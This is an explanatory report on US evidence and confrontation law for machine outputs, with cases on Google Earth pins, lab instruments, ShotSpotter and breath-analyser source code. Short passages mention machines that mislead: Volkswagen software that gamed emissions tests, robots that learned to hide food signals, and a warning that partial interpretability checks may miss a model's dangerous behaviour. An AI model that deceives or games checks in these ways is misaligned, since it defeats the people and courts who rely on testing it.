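# Accountability for AI outputs that no human can vouch for or cross-examine

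## What is missing when a machine makes the claim?

Accountability for machine outputs is a problem in evidence law, administrative law and liability law. It arises when a court or an official relies on a claim produced by a device or computer program, and no person present can say whether the claim is right or how it was produced. Breath analysers, programs that interpret DNA, and generative models, which are AI systems that produce text or images in response to a prompt, all raise the problem. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human direction, raise it for their actions as well as their claims. The problem is older than AI. The legal scholar Andrea Roth recounts in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that American courts were already dealing with blood tests and a device called the Drunk-O-Meter by the 1940s.

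The problem can arise even with simple technology, as an immigration case from the US-Mexico border shows. Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado on a dark night in a remote spot, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States after an earlier removal. He said he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. As Judge Alex Kozinski recounted in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), two agents testified that they knew the area well and had made the arrest north of the border. One of them, Agent Garcia, had also noted the coordinates from a handheld GPS device. To show where those coordinates lay, the prosecution produced a Google Earth satellite image with a digital pin, labelled with the coordinates, clearly on the US side.

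Defence counsel questioned Garcia about whether she had recorded the coordinates accurately, but could not question her about the pin because she had not made it. Although witnesses had sworn to where the arrest took place, nobody at the trial testified to the pin's position or how it got there.

The defendant argued on appeal that the pin was hearsay, roughly a second-hand statement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. Kozinski wrote that a bare satellite image, like a photograph, asserts nothing. A labelled pin does assert something, and it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. The trial record did not show who or what had placed the pin, so the judges opened Google Earth and typed in the coordinates themselves, and an identical pin appeared. They concluded that the program had generated the original, so the federal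 hearsay rule, which covers only statements by a person, did not apply.

The judges' experiment showed where the pin came from, which was what they needed for the hearsay point. It could not show that the pin was in the right place, because running the same program again on the same numbers would repeat any error in the program. They also did not test the border line on the image, which Google Earth also supplies and which is needed to tell which country the pin is in. *Case o' The Week* (2015), a blog on Ninth Circuit decisions, illustrated the problem with a map that had a pin on each side of the border, and asked readers to tell which pin a program had made and which a person had made to deceive.

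### How a court tests a person's claim

In the Anglo-American tradition, a witness ideally testifies under oath, in the presence of whoever decides the facts, and subject to cross-examination, which is questioning by the opposing side to expose error, doubt or dishonesty. The committee that drafted the US federal rules explained these conditions in a note reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013). The oath appeals to the witness's conscience. Testifying in person lets the judge and jury watch the witness, and it may make it harder to lie in front of the person the lie would hurt. Lawyers now put most weight on cross-examination, though the committee described faith in its power as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

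Cross-examination tests a witness's perception, memory and clarity, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence calls "narration". Writers often add sincerity, which the committee thought was an aspect of the other three. The committee's draft memorandum, *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, puts the list as questions: Did the witness perceive the event, and do so accurately and fully? Have later events altered the memory? Did the witness use words in their ordinary sense?

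A lawyer could ask Agent Garcia about all of these. How dark was it, and which landmarks could she see? When did she write the numbers down? She testified that the pin marked "approximately" where she had been, so how far off might it be? Did she have a reason to want the arrest to stand? The technology has rough counterparts to these weaknesses, such as a poor satellite signal, an outdated map, or a pin that looks more exact than the reading behind it. Roth calls such sources of error "black box dangers". But there is nobody to ask about them on the stand, so someone has to find out by other means.

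### Hearsay, authentication, reliability and expert evidence

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If a neighbour tells the court "Anna told me the red car ran the light", and a party offers this to prove that it did, the statement is hearsay, because Anna is not there to question. Anna is the declarant, the person who made the statement. The federal rules exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies. They define a declarant as a person, and the drafters' note adds that nothing is an assertion unless someone intends it as one. That definition decided the case of the pin. Under it, the hearsay rule excludes Anna's remark, even though a court could in principle test it by summoning her, but does not exclude a machine's output, which has no declarant to summon.

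*Authentication* means showing that an item is what its presenter says it is. A phone company's records may prove that a voicemail came from your brother's phone, and a relative may recognise his voice. Neither proves that what he said was true. A *sponsoring witness* is the person who presents an item in court and can answer questions about where it came from.

*Reliability* is the extent to which a method gives correct results when used as it was in the case. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is consistent but not reliable. Reliability also depends on conditions. A scale that works on a tiled floor may fail on carpet, and testing it on tiles will not reveal the problem.

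*Expert evidence* is opinion from someone with special knowledge. An ordinary witness must have personal knowledge of the matter, but a mechanic who never saw a crash may still tell the court that worn brake pads would have lengthened the car's stopping distance. Under the evidence rules printed by the U.S. House of Representatives with amendments up to December 2024, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

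Judges and scholars disagree about how much of this work authentication can do for machines. Kozinski accepted that a machine might malfunction or that someone might tamper with it, but treated these as authentication issues. If the defendant had objected on that ground, the prosecution would have had to establish that Google Earth was reliable and accurate, but he did not object. Roth argues that authentication rules ensure an item's relevance but not its accuracy. The federal provision on the results of a "process or system" does mention accuracy, but Roth says its drafters wrote it in 1968 to accommodate computerised business records. Roth also contrasts the pin with an object such as a bloodstained knife. Once a witness has tied the knife to the defendant's bag, jurors can look at it and judge for themselves what it proves, but looking at the pin does not tell them whether it is in the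 right place.

### Three kinds of machine

How much a human witness could add depends on the machine, and one useful way to classify machines is by where their rule for turning input into output came from. In a measuring instrument, the rule is a physical regularity, such as the stretch of a spring under a weight. In a conventional program, people wrote the rule. In a machine-learning model, developers chose a training procedure and examples, and the rule emerged from training without anyone writing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

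For each kind of machine a court might look for somebody to vouch for four separate things.

| | Design | Upkeep | Input | This particular result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring instrument, such as a laboratory scale | An engineer who knows the physics | The technician who calibrated it | The operator who placed the sample | Nobody directly, but a second instrument can repeat the measurement if the sample survives |
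| Program with written rules, such as a tax calculator | The programmers, each for a part | Whoever installs updates and corrects stored data | The person who typed in the figures | Anyone with the program's instructions and the input can retrace the steps |
| Model that learned its rules, such as an image classifier | The developers, for the training method and data but not for the rule that emerged | Whoever controls which version runs | Whoever supplied the image | Nobody can fully retrace it, but a person can sometimes check the answer against outside facts |

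The last column is weak in every row, including the first. Roth cites a federal appeal, *United States v. Washington* (2007), about a gas chromatograph, a laboratory instrument that separates the substances in a sample. The defendant wanted to treat its data as the statements of the technicians who ran it. The court answered that the technicians could not affirm or deny from their own knowledge that the blood contained drugs, and could only refer to the data the machine had printed. So long before machine learning, there was often no witness who could vouch for the result itself. The substitute for that witness differs from row to row. For an instrument it is a repeat measurement, and for a program it is a walk-through of its rules. With a large program, the walk-through may be possible only in principle, since programmers often cannot predict what their own complex software will do.

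*Robot Testimony?*, by Silverman, Arnold and Gless, offers another classification, based on the machine's output. It distinguishes raw data, which involves no processing, from measurement data, which involves only simple calculation, and "evaluative data", which combines data with the machine's assessment of it. The paper discusses a Swiss prosecution for driving while unfit, in which the driver denied having consciously noticed that he was too tired. Prosecutors replied that he should have known, because the car's driving assistants had activated alerts several times on the journey. Silverman and colleagues classify such alerts as evaluative data.

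An alert of that sort could come from either kind of software, and the difference would matter a good deal to a lawyer. If engineers had written a rule that the alert sounds after a set number of drifts out of lane within ten minutes, one of them could state the rule in court, and counsel could ask whether strong wind or roadworks would trigger it too. If a model had instead learned to distinguish recordings of tired and alert drivers, an engineer could describe the recordings and report how often the model had erred on drivers whose condition was known. But the engineer might not be able to explain why the alert sounded on that road at that moment.

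### Why nobody can vouch

People call a system a "black box" when its inner workings are hidden from them. Different obstacles can hide those workings, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

Sometimes a company knows how its program works but keeps it secret, usually to protect a product. A judge can order the company to disclose the source code (the human-readable instructions the software is built from), on confidential terms if necessary, or to let the other side test the program with different inputs.

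Sometimes the knowledge exists but the witness in court lacks it, as was the case with Agent Garcia. The prosecution could have called a better-informed witness without obtaining any secrets from Google. Kozinski suggested a Google Earth programmer or someone who often works with the program and relies on it. A programmer could describe how the software turns coordinates into a point on the image, whereas a regular user could report only that pins had matched known places in the past. Judges can also appoint their own expert under the federal rules, and any party may cross-examine that expert.

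Sometimes no one, including its makers, can interpret the system. Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, writes that some results of deep neural networks "will not be fully explainable" without giving up the complexity that makes the networks useful. Disclosure alone does not solve this, because a party that obtained every number inside a large model still could not tell from them why it produced a particular output. The party could, however, run the model on cases of its own choosing, which points to a more promising remedy, a validation study. Such a study tests the system on cases with known answers to measure how often it errs. Roth favours testing software before trial generally, partly because a program does not necessarily change from one case to the next, so one set of tests can serve many trials. If nobody can test a system under the conditions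 of the case, the remaining options are to use a simpler system or to do without one.

Researchers are trying to reduce this last obstacle. Barez and colleagues survey methods that identify meaningful patterns inside a model, trace how they influence one another, and alter them to see whether the output changes. These methods give real but partial knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that people could examine some of a model's mechanisms and judge it safe when the dangerous behaviour sits in a part nobody examined. They also report that current tools of this kind give AI agents that investigate other models no clear advantage over simply trying inputs and watching outputs. A court has reason to be wary, because a jury could mistake a partial account of a model's workings for a full one.

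### Vouching, explaining and answering

This report continues to use "vouch" only in the narrow sense of knowing that a result is right. Vouching is different from explaining a result, which means saying why it came out as it did, and from answering for it, which means bearing the consequences if it is wrong.

A good human witness tends to supply all of these together, so they are easy to confuse. Garcia could say that she had checked the coordinates, describe how she took them, and face a perjury charge if she lied. With a machine, one can be present without the others. A driver who has compared a car's odometer with roadside markers for years can vouch for it without knowing how it works. An engineer can explain exactly why shower steam set off a smoke alarm, and the explanation shows that the alarm was wrong. A firm may have to pay for damage from a product whose fault nobody there can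 explain. An expert who reads out a program's figure in court may supply little of any of them. Roth warns that such testimony can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while nobody examines the source of the figure.

Philosophers have also approached answerability by asking whether an AI system can assert anything at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. They argue that a language model with only its initial training does not meet the first requirement, and that one trained further for correctness may meet the first but still does not meet the second. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists several writers who hold that chatbots do assert, alongside the older objection that assertion involves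 deciding to say something that does or does not match one's beliefs.

US hearsay law does not depend on that debate, because its definition mentions only persons. The requirement of sanctions is still useful to a lawyer because it separates the accuracy of an output from the question of who is accountable for its errors. A model could be right far more often than any human expert and still face no sanctions for being wrong. Butlin and Viebahn also consider people who use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions" on their own behalf. A solicitor who signs a letter drafted by a model is answerable for it, but may be no better able than the model's developers to explain why it contains a particular sentence.

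## Why do courts rarely treat a machine as a witness?

A defendant in an American criminal trial who cannot use the hearsay rule against a machine can try a constitutional argument instead. The Confrontation Clause, part of the Sixth Amendment, gives the accused the right to be "confronted with the witnesses against him". It has no role in civil cases, but a legislature cannot repeal it as it could a rule of evidence. Judges have nearly always refused to extend it to machines, and their usual reasoning runs like this:

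1. Federal Rule of Evidence 801 limits hearsay to statements by a person, so a machine's output, like the Google Earth pin, is not hearsay.
2. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court has applied the Confrontation Clause only to "testimonial hearsay".
3. The Clause therefore does not reach a machine's output.

A statement is testimonial, roughly, if its main purpose was to provide evidence for a later prosecution. A shopkeeper's account to detectives of last week's robbery usually qualifies, but a call for help during the robbery usually does not. Before *Crawford*, a judge could admit an absent witness's statement after finding it reliable, as Justice Elena Kagan recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Now, to use a testimonial statement, the prosecution must produce the witness, however reliable the statement seems, unless the witness is unavailable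 and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

Judges also give reasons that do not depend on the definition of hearsay. In *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, Welton (2024) found three in the case law: the Confrontation Clause concerns only human witnesses, authentication already deals with doubts about reliability, and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

### Machine output in the lower courts

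The leading case is *United States v. Washington*, a 2007 appeal in which a driver tried to attribute a gas chromatograph's data to the technicians who ran it. The instruments had detected alcohol and the drug PCP in his blood. The laboratory's director, Dr Levine, explained the results in court, but the technicians did not testify. The majority attributed the data to the machines, but a dissenting judge replied that the technicians had helped to produce the results, which "must therefore be attributed to the technicians".

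The technicians knew things that the data could not show, such as whose blood went into the machine, though the majority was right that none of them had perceived a drug in the blood. In *Highlighting the Failure of Criminal Courts to Adequately Test Machine Evidence*, Laguardia (2020) relays this objection from the legal scholar Brian Sites, who asks how the court could connect the sample to the defendant without hearing from anyone who had tested it. According to Laguardia, the courts thought Washington should have subpoenaed the technicians himself. Two years later, in a case about laboratory certificates, the Supreme Court rejected that kind of answer because a subpoena does not help if the witness is unavailable or refuses to appear.

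Other courts followed *Washington* for breath tests, urine tests, DNA results and devices outside the laboratory. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit repeated its view that "nothing said by a machine is hearsay". One exception Roth cites is a 2008 Delaware decision that excluded driving times from the website MapQuest as hearsay.

Some judges have treated the idea of confronting a machine as absurd. In *United States v. Moon* (2008), the Seventh Circuit asked "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" and added that bringing laboratory ovens and centrifuges into court would help nobody. It thought an expert could answer the important questions, which were whether the laboratory had done the work properly and what the readings meant.

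Courts have since applied the same reasoning to much newer technology. At a Pennsylvania assault trial in 2019, prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a program designed to detect gunfire, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired twice at a particular place and time. The state's Superior Court held that he could not cross-examine the source of the report, because a computer system had generated it automatically and no one individual was its author. It also held that the report was not made mainly for use in a later prosecution, which would have defeated his claim anyway. Welton cites press reports that one Massachusetts police station found the program worked less than half the time, and that company employees routinely modified results when police asked. Weeden could have raised both points without questioning the machine itself if the court had ordered disclosure of the error rates or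 let him call the programmers.

### The analyst behind the report

The Supreme Court has been much more receptive to demands for cross-examination when a person reports the machine's results. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts to prove that a powder was cocaine, but none of the analysts testified. The Court rejected the state's argument that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule. It reasoned that laboratory tests are open to manipulation and mistake like other evidence, and that a lawyer could have asked the analysts which tests they ran and whether they had the skill to interpret the results.

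*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) came closer to the question of machines. An analyst had used a gas chromatograph to measure a driver's blood alcohol and signed a certificate, but by the trial his laboratory had put him on unpaid leave, and a colleague testified in his place. New Mexico's highest court accepted this because it considered the analyst a "mere scrivener" who had copied down the machine's figure. The Supreme Court disagreed because he had also certified other things, including that the sample reached him with its seal intact. His colleague could not say what the analyst had observed, or whether misconduct explained his leave. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the state had not tried to introduce the machine's printout alone, so she left that question undecided.

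A single blood report can therefore contain both machine output and human statements. Most courts would treat the printed alcohol level as the machine's output and admit it without a right of confrontation. A signed note that the seal was intact and the technician followed the usual procedure is a person's statement, and if it is testimonial, its author must testify. An expert who tells the jury that such a level would impair a driver is giving an opinion in person, and the defence can question it. Roth sees a perverse incentive for prosecutors to automate more of the work if they face less scrutiny when human involvement is less obvious, even though people still choose the settings and assumptions behind the result.

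*Smith* concerned whether prosecutors could avoid *Bullcoming* by having a substitute analyst give his own opinion. Elizabeth Rast tested items seized from Jason Smith and identified methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. She left the laboratory before the trial, so Arizona called Greggory Longoni, who had not done the testing. He told the jury what Rast's records showed, then gave what the state called his "independent opinion" of each item. Arizona argued that the jury heard about the records only to understand his reasoning, not as proof that they were true. Justice Kagan rejected that distinction. If Rast had tested the wrong bag, Longoni's opinion would have been worthless, so her records helped the prosecution only if they were true. All nine justices voted to set aside the Arizona decision, but they left the state court to consider whether the records were testimonial.

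Part of Kagan's reasoning in *Smith* could help a defendant who wants to confront a machine. She wrote that evidence rules do not control whether the prosecution is using a statement for its truth, and that judges must decide this for themselves when the Constitution is at stake. The standard argument about machines uses an evidence rule, the definition in Rule 801, to decide what the Constitution covers. The justices did not have to examine that argument in *Smith*.

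### How far does *Smith* reach?

Rast's notes were a person's words, but the right outcome is less clear when a substitute expert ignores the absent analyst's conclusions and works directly from the machine's data. Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, calls the *Smith* holding narrow but notes that it has already raised new questions, and state judges disagree about this one.

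Massachusetts's highest court took the strict view in 2025. According to *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert witnesses* (2025), Justice Wendlandt read *Smith* as ruling out an "independent" opinion based solely on the absent analyst's notes, report and raw data. Justices Serge Georges Jr. and Frank Gaziano agreed that the conviction could not stand, but thought the majority had taken *Smith* too far. They distinguished an expert who reviews raw machine data and draws her own conclusions. In the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *State of Maine v. Rochelle Gleason* (2025), a toxicologist based her opinion on tests others had performed. *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause* (Ankney, 2025) reports that the court threw out the conviction.

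North Carolina law is more favourable to prosecutors. The UNC School of Government's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* describes *State v. Lester* (2025), in which the state supreme court held that data from an automatic process is neither testimonial nor hearsay, so an expert may testify to it. The case was about phone records, but the court gave a gas chromatograph's analysis of blood as another example of such data. This gives prosecutors an alternative to relying on an absent analyst's report. The UNC School of Government's *Confrontation Clause Update* tells defence lawyers that substitute testimony has become harder to justify and lists machine-generated data among the theories now "emerging" to support it.

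The comparison between phone records and blood tests is doubtful. A phone network logs a call without anyone handling a sample, whereas a chromatograph's printout is evidence against a defendant only if somebody put the defendant's blood in the machine. An expert who reads the printout later has to take an absent person's word for that. The same problem arose in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), where a state analyst matched the defendant to a DNA profile from a private laboratory without knowing whether the profile really came from the victim's swabs. Five justices thought her testimony relied on the truth of the laboratory's report, but the defendant lost because one of them ruled against him on another ground.

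A week after *Smith*, prosecutors asked a trial judge to let a DNA analyst testify despite the new ruling, according to the New Mexico Court of Appeals' *State v. Gabaldon* (2026). The analyst had drawn her own conclusions, but from machine data on samples that other technicians had prepared. A defence-side brief to the Supreme Court, *Johns v. Georgia Amicus* (2026), argued that lower courts had not heeded *Smith*.

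### Roth's case for testing machines

Roth agrees with the courts that a machine's output is not hearsay and that the programmer is not its real author. A programmer influences a machine's conclusions much as a doctoral supervisor influences an expert's, and nobody calls the supervisor to testify. But Roth objects to courts then treating the output like a physical object. Jurors have to decide whether to believe the output, so they need a way to find out how it might be wrong.

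Some of Roth's "black box dangers" come from a machine's design. Although a machine cannot be insincere, its makers can design it to mislead. Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report false emissions figures during tests. A machine can also learn to mislead. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have shown the others where the food was.

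Machine output can also be misunderstood, like a human witness's unclear speech. A diagnostic program might report that a patient "most likely" died of a particular condition without indicating whether the probability is 55 per cent or 95. A jury might also mistake a thermometer's correct reading of the air from a cooling duct for the temperature of the room.

A machine can analyze data incorrectly, much as a human witness can misperceive an event. The error can come from a coding mistake, a bad assumption or unrepresentative training examples. Roth imagines a surveillance program that learns from recordings of three hundred street encounters that people who shake hands three times in a row are probably dealing drugs. That pattern might hold in those recordings but not elsewhere.

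One reply is that machines do not think or intend anything, so they cannot be credible or otherwise. Roth answers that the law tests credibility in order to reach accurate decisions, and that the need for testing does not depend on whether the source has a mind. Jeffrey Bellin, another legal scholar, has proposed widening the hearsay rule, but Roth opposes a general exclusion of risky machines. It would be hard to draft, and it could keep out useful and fairly accurate evidence such as Google Earth's merely because the defence had not seen the code. The proposed safeguards mostly give the jury more information:

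- Developers of software for use in court would have to follow industry standards for design and testing. A public committee could set the most important assumptions, and operators would keep logs of calibration and inputs.
- Before trial, the other side could try its own inputs and, where necessary, read the source code. It could also see earlier outputs, such as the near matches that a fingerprint database returned along with the defendant's prints.
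- Judges would apply the reliability rules for experts to the machine itself, including the software that carries out its method, and would count software engineers among the relevant scientific community.
- At trial, lawyers could challenge a machine with its own inconsistent results or with evidence of its makers' bias. Some cases might require testimony from the programmer or the person who entered the data.
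- Judges could warn juries about errors they tend to overlook, or require supporting evidence, perhaps from a second machine.

Legislators and rule-makers could adopt all of these without touching the Constitution. Roth nevertheless argues that the Confrontation Clause should cover some machines, especially secret software built to produce evidence for prosecutors. In England before the American founding, justices of the peace took sworn statements in private, and the Crown used them at trial in place of the witnesses. Defendants faced an impressive document that they could not question. Justice Goodwin Liu of California worried in a 2012 dissent that courts might gradually recreate this practice "through machines instead of magistrates."

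The historical comparison is strongest for software that the state commissions to accuse people. It is weaker for a phone network or a mapping service, which would produce the same output even if no one were ever prosecuted. If judges did accept machines as witnesses, much of this output would probably still fall outside the Confrontation Clause because it is not testimonial.

*Crawford* also poses a difficulty because it described confrontation as a particular procedure, cross-examination. Roth prefers *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), in which the Supreme Court let child witnesses testify by closed-circuit television and treated rigorous testing as the Confrontation Clause's central concern. Roth concedes that *Crawford* arguably rejected that approach. Yet *Crawford* also held that a judge's confidence in a statement is no substitute for letting the defendant test it. Courts that tell a defendant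 to rely on authentication offer even less protection than the reliability finding that *Crawford* rejected for human witnesses.

### People, processes or both?

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn proposed a different reform in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). They argue that evidence law grew up around eyewitnesses and confessions, while modern trials increasingly depend on standardised processes such as chemical tests and automatic records. They would keep the existing rules for evidence based on a person's judgment. "Process-based" evidence would have its own rules, under which the other side could obtain calibration results, operating procedures and performance reviews, and test the process on known samples. On this view, *Melendez-Diaz* was a mistake, because a chemist who has run thousands of identical tests will not remember the one in question and has little to add by testifying in person.

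Roth replied to Cheng and Nunn in *Beyond Cross-Examination* that most evidence is part personal and part process. Cheng and Nunn class a forensic hair comparison as personal, but the examiner also relies on training, office protocols and other people's studies. They class a DNA laboratory's profile as a process, but an analyst may have decided when to override the standard settings. Even an eyewitness who picks a face from a set of photographs is taking part in a procedure, and how police arranged the photographs can affect the choice.

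The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Roth supports most of the new tools and wants to extend them to people. Cheng and Nunn's own example shows why. They would treat a perfume tester who merely sniffs two fragrances and announces a difference as an ordinary witness, but the most useful thing to know about him is how often he is wrong. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth makes the same complaint about eyewitnesses and information from animals, such as a dog trained to detect accelerants after a fire.

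Both sides are partly right about *Melendez-Diaz*. The certificates reported a machine's result, but in them the chemists also vouched under oath for their own handling of the test. That handling can go badly wrong, as in one crime-laboratory scandal Laguardia mentions, in which a chemist sabotaged more than 20,000 drug cases. But Cheng and Nunn are probably right that an honest chemist would not remember the test and a dishonest one might lie again. Roth accepts that cross-examination may achieve little here and suggests that laboratories preserve and disclose their maintenance and contamination logs.

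### What confronting a machine would take

Whether live questioning can expose an error depends on where the error arose. Someone who put a thermometer by a cooling duct could clear up the mistake in one answer. But a technician who tested a Volkswagen's emissions could have honestly described a flawless procedure, because the deception was in the car's software. Roth notes that in litigation over sudden acceleration in the Toyota Camry, some software faults became apparent only when an expert reviewed the source code. Roth also observes that cross-examination does not seem to have helped in any of the known wrongful convictions based on junk science.

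Programmers can testify about some errors that operators cannot, and courts exaggerate how hard it is to find the right programmer. As Welton explains, software teams keep their code in repositories that record who wrote each line and how it has changed. The record is imperfect, since the last "author" of a line may only have added a space, but engineers use it every day to trace faults. A more serious limit is that the programmer may know nothing about the particular result, and a trained model may have no written rule for the programmer to explain.

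Welton assumes that defendants should have a right to confront machines and asks which methods would make that right worth having. One is wider discovery, the exchange of information between the parties before trial. Another is "tinkering", letting the defence run the machine on inputs the defence chooses. The best choice varies with the technology.

| Method | What it can expose | Where it falls short |
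|---|---|---|
| Questioning the operator | The inputs and settings a person chose, and how that person interpreted the output | The operator usually cannot explain the software and may not remember a routine test |
| Questioning a programmer | The reasons for a threshold, or the quirks of a large program | The programmer may be remote from the result in dispute |
| Reading the source code | Mistakes in rules that people wrote | Review is expensive, and the code reveals little about patterns a model learned |
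| Wider discovery | Error rates, training data, maintenance records and earlier outputs | An error rate requires cases with known answers, and old data may be gone |
| Access to the machine | Whether the result changes when the defence changes an input | Nobody can exactly recreate some inputs, such as a person's responses during a lie-detector test |

Source code would probably have been a poor choice for Weeden, because ShotSpotter relies partly on machine learning. Error rates would have been cheaper to examine and easier for a jury to follow. For a driver-drowsiness detector, access to the detector itself might be better still, because defence lawyers could test whether a pothole produces the same steering signal as a tired driver, or whether the detector labels people of some races as drowsy more often.

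Exercising a right of this kind would also take money and time. One defendant had to pay $15,000 for a review of a DNA program's code, and a public defender could not pay that in every case. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, since civil courts already protect them with confidentiality orders. Judges would have to decide which method suits which machine, and some have seemed reluctant to. New York's highest court, for example, held in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) that the Confrontation Clause does not require disclosure of source code. Judges would also have to decide what happens when a developer has not kept the training data. Welton asks whether they should exclude the machine's output, which would give developers a reason to keep better records, or admit it and offer the defendant another way to test it.

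Both scholars think reform can begin without the Supreme Court. Welton suggests that legislatures could widen discovery or remove trade-secret protection in criminal cases. Roth acknowledges that constitutional litigation is slow and that it may be better to seek a workable rule for challenging machines without making a constitutional claim.

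## What did legal challenges to breath analysers achieve?

Lawyers for accused drunk drivers have obtained much of the access to machines that Roth and Welton recommend. They got the source code in New Jersey and Minnesota, and eventually the calibration records in Massachusetts. The New Jersey lawyers also heard from the manufacturer's programmer. These cases test in practice what each kind of access reveals.

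### From absorbed light to a blood figure

The driver blows into a small chamber, and the machine shines infrared light through it. Alcohol absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, so the more alcohol there is in the breath, the less light reaches the detector on the far side. The relation is logarithmic:

log₁₀(I₀ / I) = k × L × c

Here I₀ is the light that reaches the detector through clean air, I is the light that reaches it through the breath, L is the length of the light's path, c is the concentration of alcohol, and k is a constant for alcohol at that wavelength. Technicians expose the machine to vapour from solutions of known strength and adjust it until the readings match, rather than working out k from theory. Any mistake about the strength of the solutions therefore affects every later test.

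The machine measures alcohol in the breath, but New Jersey's main drunk-driving law sets its limit, 0.08 per cent, for alcohol in the blood. The conversion is based on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. A reading of 0.080 means 0.080 grams of alcohol in 210 litres of breath, which under this assumption corresponds to 0.080 grams in 100 millilitres of blood.

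Blood-to-breath alcohol ratios differ from person to person. If a driver's ratio is 1,800:1, a reading of 0.080 corresponds to a blood level of 0.080 × 1,800 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.069, which is under the limit. For a driver whose ratio is 2,400:1, the same reading corresponds to about 0.091. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court approved the standard ratio of 2,100:1 because it understates blood alcohol for the vast majority of people, as a defence expert conceded. The judges called the share of people for whom it overstates the level "extraordinarily small". This is a good reason to trust breath tests in general, but it doesn't help a driver whose ratio is 1,800:1, because nobody measures that driver's ratio.

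Many legislatures avoid the need to convert breath alcohol to blood alcohol by defining the offence by breath alcohol, typically as 0.08 grams per 210 litres of breath. Under such a law, a driver with a blood-to-breath ratio of 1,800:1 who reaches that limit is guilty whatever a blood test would have found.

### The Alcotest's source code

*Chun* began when twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110. It measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that turns alcohol into an electric current. The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to disclose the source code, so the retired judge whom the court had appointed to hear the evidence had to rely on "black box" tests, which check whether a machine correctly identifies samples of known strength. The justices saw "considerable force" in the argument that a machine that keeps passing such tests needs no further explanation.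 But after Draeger joined the case in 2007, they let each side pay a software firm to read the code.

The defence's expert alleged thousands of programming errors, but the court found no evidence that most of them were more than matters of style or theory. Draeger's own expert identified the one fault that could produce a wrong result. If a driver's first two breaths gave readings too far apart, the machine asked for a third, which made six readings in all. The program had reserved memory for only four, so it corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported a higher figure for the driver. The printout still listed all six readings correctly, so the court could order prosecutors to recalculate old results.

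Black-box tests would probably have missed this fault because it arose only when readings disagreed, and samples from one known solution give closely matching readings.

Neither firm noticed that the code could also raise the fuel cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. The adjustment compensated for ageing cells, which react more slowly and read low. Draeger had always described the two measurements as "completely independent". Brian Shaffer, the programmer responsible for the code, disclosed the adjustment near the end of his testimony. The court thought it scientifically sound, but ordered the state to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year so that technicians would replace old cells sooner. It also ordered the state to restore a function, disabled in New Jersey's version, that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic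 error.

The court's most serious objection was to how much the Alcotest allowed readings to differ, a problem that could be found without a code review. The device accepts two breaths only if their four readings agree within a set tolerance. An earlier trial court had misdescribed that tolerance in a way that doubled it. Dr Thomas Brettell, who ran the state's forensic laboratory, admitted that he knew the description was mathematically wrong, but the state had Draeger program the wider range anyway, partly to reduce the number of third tests. Third tests almost disappeared after the change, according to a comparison of test data from before and after it.

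The court gave an example of a driver whose readings were 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with a mean of 0.086. The proper tolerance runs from 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 reading falls outside it and the driver should blow again. The doubled tolerance, from 0.076 to 0.096, would have let the machine accept all four readings and report 0.08, enough to convict. The court barred prosecutors from using such results to prove that a driver was over the limit.

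Correcting the software took much longer than finding the faults. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that five years later the original defendants complained that the state had still not made the revisions, but the court again ruled that the test was reliable. Outside researchers had little chance to check the test themselves because the state's contract with Draeger prohibited "reverse engineering" tests, according to the Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*.

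### Six years of litigation in Minnesota

In 2006 a Minnesota driver named Dale Underdahl asked for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, an infrared breath analyser made by CMI. He won access in a civil case about his licence, but the state's highest court set a stricter test for criminal cases. MPR News' *Court allows challenge to breathalyzer's reliability* (2009) reported its ruling in *State v. Underdahl* that defendants could have the code only if they showed it would help their defence. Underdahl failed because he had not explained how it would, while another driver, Timothy Brunner, succeeded.

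The rule is awkward for defendants, who must say what the code might reveal before they have seen it. Brunner met this requirement with evidence about other machines. According to the Legal Examiner, the court cited written testimony by David Wagner, a computer scientist, on how source code had helped people find defects in voting machines.

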